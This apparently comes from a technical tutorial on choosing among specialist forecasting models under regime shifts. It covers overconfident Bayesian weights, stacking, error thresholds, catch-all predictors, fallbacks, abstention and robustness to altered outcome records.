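Relative scores can strongly favour one predictor even when neither is better. Suppose the true average is 21, halfway between the forecasts of A and B. Each outcome is then equally likely to favour either predictor, and the accumulated evidence follows a random walk with steps of about 2 nats. After 100 steps of plain exponential weights, there is an 82% chance that one predictor holds more than 99% of the weight, even though the best forecast is the equal average of the two.

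*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) found false confidence in an influential study of the US economy, which compared nine versions of a macroeconomic model and gave one of them a probability of 99%. Oelrich and colleagues recalculated the probabilities on 1,000 resamples of the data. Some version exceeded 99% in 35% of the samples, but it was not always the same one, and five different versions did so at least once. They also prove for linear models that the evidence varies more from sample to sample when the candidate models differ widely and when those models underestimate the noise. The members of a bank of specialists differ by design, so the bank is especially prone to false confidence.

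More data need not help. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) points out that when the true process is not on the list, Bayesian averaging eventually gives all the weight to the single closest model. Stacking chooses the weights that make the combined forecast best, which in the halfway example would be about half each. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a worse failure. In their simulations, the noise varied with the input but every model assumed it was constant, and the weight moved to ever more complex models that predicted badly. Slowing the updates with a learning rate below the standard one, chosen from the data, repaired the forecasts and did little harm when the models were right. But in the halfway example, multiplying the standard rate by 0.4, the value they report for one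 simulation, only lowers the chance of a false winner after 100 steps from 82% to 57%.

An *absolute error threshold* tests whether even the best predictor is good enough. In the running example, the right predictor's average squared error over 20 steps exceeds 2 only about 0.5% of the time. If a new regime averages 24, two above predictor B's forecast, B's squared error averages 5, and the 20-step average passes 2 after about five steps. Doubling the noise would also push the error past the threshold, but the signs of the errors often distinguish the two cases. Noisier outcomes still scatter evenly around the forecast, while the new regime's outcomes lie mostly above it. Setting the threshold also requires knowing the usual noise. On processor-usage data from Amazon's cloud, Gafni and colleagues' detector worked with the noise set at 1 or 4, but at 0.5 it raised so many false alarms that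 its error kept growing.

The same test can be built into the weights by adding a *catch-all* predictor with a very wide spread. In regime A, a catch-all that forecasts 21 with a standard deviation of 10 scores about 1.8 nats per step worse than predictor A, so its weight stays small. When the outcome is 30, it scores 29 nats better than predictor B in one step. It responds much more slowly to small departures, gaining only about 0.15 nats per step on B when the new regime averages 24. MBCD's imaginary model for unknown regimes works the same way. The test needs prediction errors because the inputs may not distinguish new regimes from known ones. In Zhao's experiments with walking robots, methods that used the input to separate known shifts from new ones did little better than chance.

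When the selector detects a regime missing from the bank, it can switch immediately to a *safe fallback*, which doesn't depend on data from the new regime. The rule-based planner in the driving tests and the option of applying no correction in Zhao's controller were both fallbacks of this kind. A fallback is usually worse than a specialist in familiar conditions, so it should take over only when the specialists fail.

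Training a *new predictor* gives better results in the long run but needs data. If the new regime differs only by a constant offset, averaging the outcomes seen so far adds about 5 to the total squared error over 100 steps, while staying with predictor B in the regime that averages 24 adds 400. A neural network needs far more examples, and it learns from the wrong ones if the selector misjudges when the regime began. Setting too strict a standard for existing predictors also fills the bank with duplicates, as with RL-CD's quality threshold.

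*Abstention* means issuing no forecast and leaving the decision to a person or another system. It is the best choice when a wrong forecast would do more harm than the handover and someone is ready to take over. An electricity supplier has to schedule tomorrow's generation regardless, so abstaining only moves the problem to someone else. A sensible order for most systems is to use the fallback at once, start training a new predictor if the regime persists, and hand over decisions for which even the fallback is too risky.

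### Outcomes that someone has altered

A selector relies on recorded outcomes, so a faulty sensor or anyone who can alter the record can influence which predictor it uses. Suppose regime A is active and fixed share with $\alpha=0.01$ gives predictor A 99% of the weight. One outcome wrongly recorded as 25 provides 8 nats of evidence for predictor B and raises B's weight to about 96%. If the evidence from any single outcome is capped at 2 nats, it takes three false readings to overturn the weights, but the cap also slows the response to real changes.

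Theorists have worked out how much such interference can achieve. In *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020), the predictors' losses come from a fixed distribution, an adversary alters the losses that the learner observes, and the learner is judged on the true ones. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, proved that exponential weights with a gradually decreasing learning rate has a regret of order

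$$\frac{\ln N}{\Delta}+\sqrt{\frac{C\ln N}{\Delta}},$$

where $C$ is the total amount of alteration and $\Delta$ is the gap in average loss between the best predictor and the next best. With ten predictors, a gap of 0.1 and a total alteration of 1,000, the two terms are 23 and 152, ignoring constants. The regret thus rises with the square root of the interference, and Ito proved that no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

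The square-root growth in harm holds only if the learner is judged on the altered losses. If it is judged on the true losses, the harm can grow in proportion to the total alteration. For example, hiding a gap of 0.1 per round between two predictors for 10,000 rounds takes a total alteration of 1,000. A selector choosing blindly between them then loses an average of 0.05 more per round than the better predictor, or 500 in all.

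Both results assume a single regime. If regimes can change, someone who alters the outcomes for long enough produces the same record as a real change, and no rule based only on the record can distinguish the two. Lowering the share or raising the detection threshold makes a selector harder to mislead, but only by making it slower to respond to real changes. A second sensor or an occasional check by a person can distinguish the two, as long as whoever altered the record can't also alter that second source.
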